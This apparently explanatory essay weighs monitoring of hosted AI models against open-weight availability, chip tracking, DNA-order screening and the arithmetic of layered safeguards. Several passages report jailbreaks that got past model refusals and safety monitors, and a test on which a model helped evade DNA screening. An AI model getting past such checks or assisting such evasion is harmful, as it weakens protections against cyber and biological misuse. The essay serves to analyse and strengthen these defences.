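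The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and trail the leading public models by some months. That gap can mean a large difference in ability. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Sol solved 34, and Astra, which is two months newer, solved 86. Shao reports that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber built exploits for more than five times as many Linux flaws as a July study had with Sol.

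Critics of monitoring can reasonably argue that an attacker whom OpenAI blocks can switch to an open-weight model, while honest users put up with false flags and lost privacy. Some security researchers complain that limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, critics argued that open models could already do similar things, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models* reports.

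If open-weight models stay six months behind the leading models, anything the leading models can do today will be available without monitoring in six months. Copies of the open-weight models will remain in circulation even if their developers later regret releasing them.

Defenders of monitoring can reply that six months is valuable. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which organisations can strengthen their systems before advanced attack abilities spread. If providers stopped monitoring now, attackers would get those abilities at once. The companies' threat reports also show that criminals still use hosted models even though open ones exist, and monitoring can expose their operations as well as block them.

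I find the reply more convincing for misuse that requires the strongest models than for ordinary misuse. An open-weight model can already write a fraudulent email, so blocking that request on a leading model prevents little harm unless flagging it exposes a larger operation. The best models are still well ahead at finding new flaws in well-protected systems, so blocking those requests can prevent more harm.

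The value of a delay also depends on what defenders can do with it. In cybersecurity, they can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers get equally capable models. In biology, developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than issuing a software update, and nobody can prepare vaccines in advance for every possible pathogen. Monitoring still delays the danger, but society needs other defences by the time the delay ends.

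A closed model can also lose its protection if someone steals it. Anthropic (2026) cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A government that stole a leading model could run it without the provider's monitors.

### Controls on chips and DNA

Some controls work without access to users' conversations. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose tracking advanced AI chips and adding features that reveal their location, so that governments can keep the chips from terrorists and hostile states. Cloud companies that rent out chips could also check their customers' identities. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed such checks for foreign customers.

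A cloud company can measure how many chips a customer uses and for how long without reading any prompts. This could reveal someone training a powerful model, which takes thousands of chips working for weeks. It would rarely reveal someone misusing a finished model, because many large open-weight models can run on a single server with eight chips, and that customer's usage would look like that of thousands of ordinary businesses.

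Checks on DNA orders come much closer to the harm. Many biologists buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, its staff can check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order, then fill or refuse it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this practice as a model for AI companies.

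Unlike monitoring, DNA screening works the same way whether the buyer got advice from ChatGPT, an open-weight model or a textbook. It therefore remains useful when a provider's monitor fails or when no provider is involved.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA has some of the same weaknesses as monitoring instructions to AI systems. In a test approved by the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology obtained fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 36 of 38 companies. Each company normally sees only its own orders, just as each AI provider normally sees only the instructions sent to its own systems.

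AI can also make DNA screening harder. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening software missed many AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins. After developers improved the software, it caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 set a new high score on a test, run by SecureBio, of evading DNA screening. AI providers should treat requests for help evading screening as a serious warning sign, because an attacker who gets that help can also weaken a later safeguard.

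### How much do several layers help?

If one layer of protection misses a share m₁ of harmful attempts, and the next layer misses a share m₂ of the attempts that reach it, then:

share that gets past both = m₁ × m₂

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of misuse attempts when tested alone. If their errors are independent, the second layer misses 10% of what the first missed, and 1% of attempts get through. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% get through. If both miss exactly the same attempts, the second layer adds nothing, and 10% get through.

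In practice, layers of safeguards often miss many of the same harmful examples. In OpenAI's hard biology test, the checks on prompts and answers together missed 5.2% of harmful examples, four times the 1.3% expected if their errors were independent. The cybersecurity checks' errors overlapped to a similar degree.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes Daybreak Blue, which removes the blocks imposed by request screening but keeps the model's trained refusals. Its results help separate the effect of monitoring from that of refusals. For the most advanced cyber requests, removing the blocks raised the completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, so the refusals were already stopping nearly everything. For proof-of-concept exploits, the rate rose from 5% to 90%, so screening had been responsible for almost all the blocking.

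Those requests were not disguised, however, and a jailbreak can change the result. OpenAI's best jailbreak overcame nearly all of Sol's refusals but few of the monitors' blocks, while the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks got past both. Even if the model and the monitors fail independently on an ordinary test set, someone looking for a weakness they share may still find one.

Safeguards are less likely to fail at the same time if they use different evidence. Refusals and monitors mostly depend on the same conversation, so clever wording can defeat both. But clever wording can't give an attacker a verified employer or change the DNA sequence they order from a synthesis company. Adding DNA screening to an AI monitor may therefore reduce the danger more than adding a second AI monitor that would catch the same share of attempts on its own.

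Extra layers also produce more false alarms. If two layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, either can block a request by itself, and their errors are independent, together they block about 2% (1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02). Trusted access can reduce these false alarms by removing some blocks for people who have given the provider a reason to trust them.
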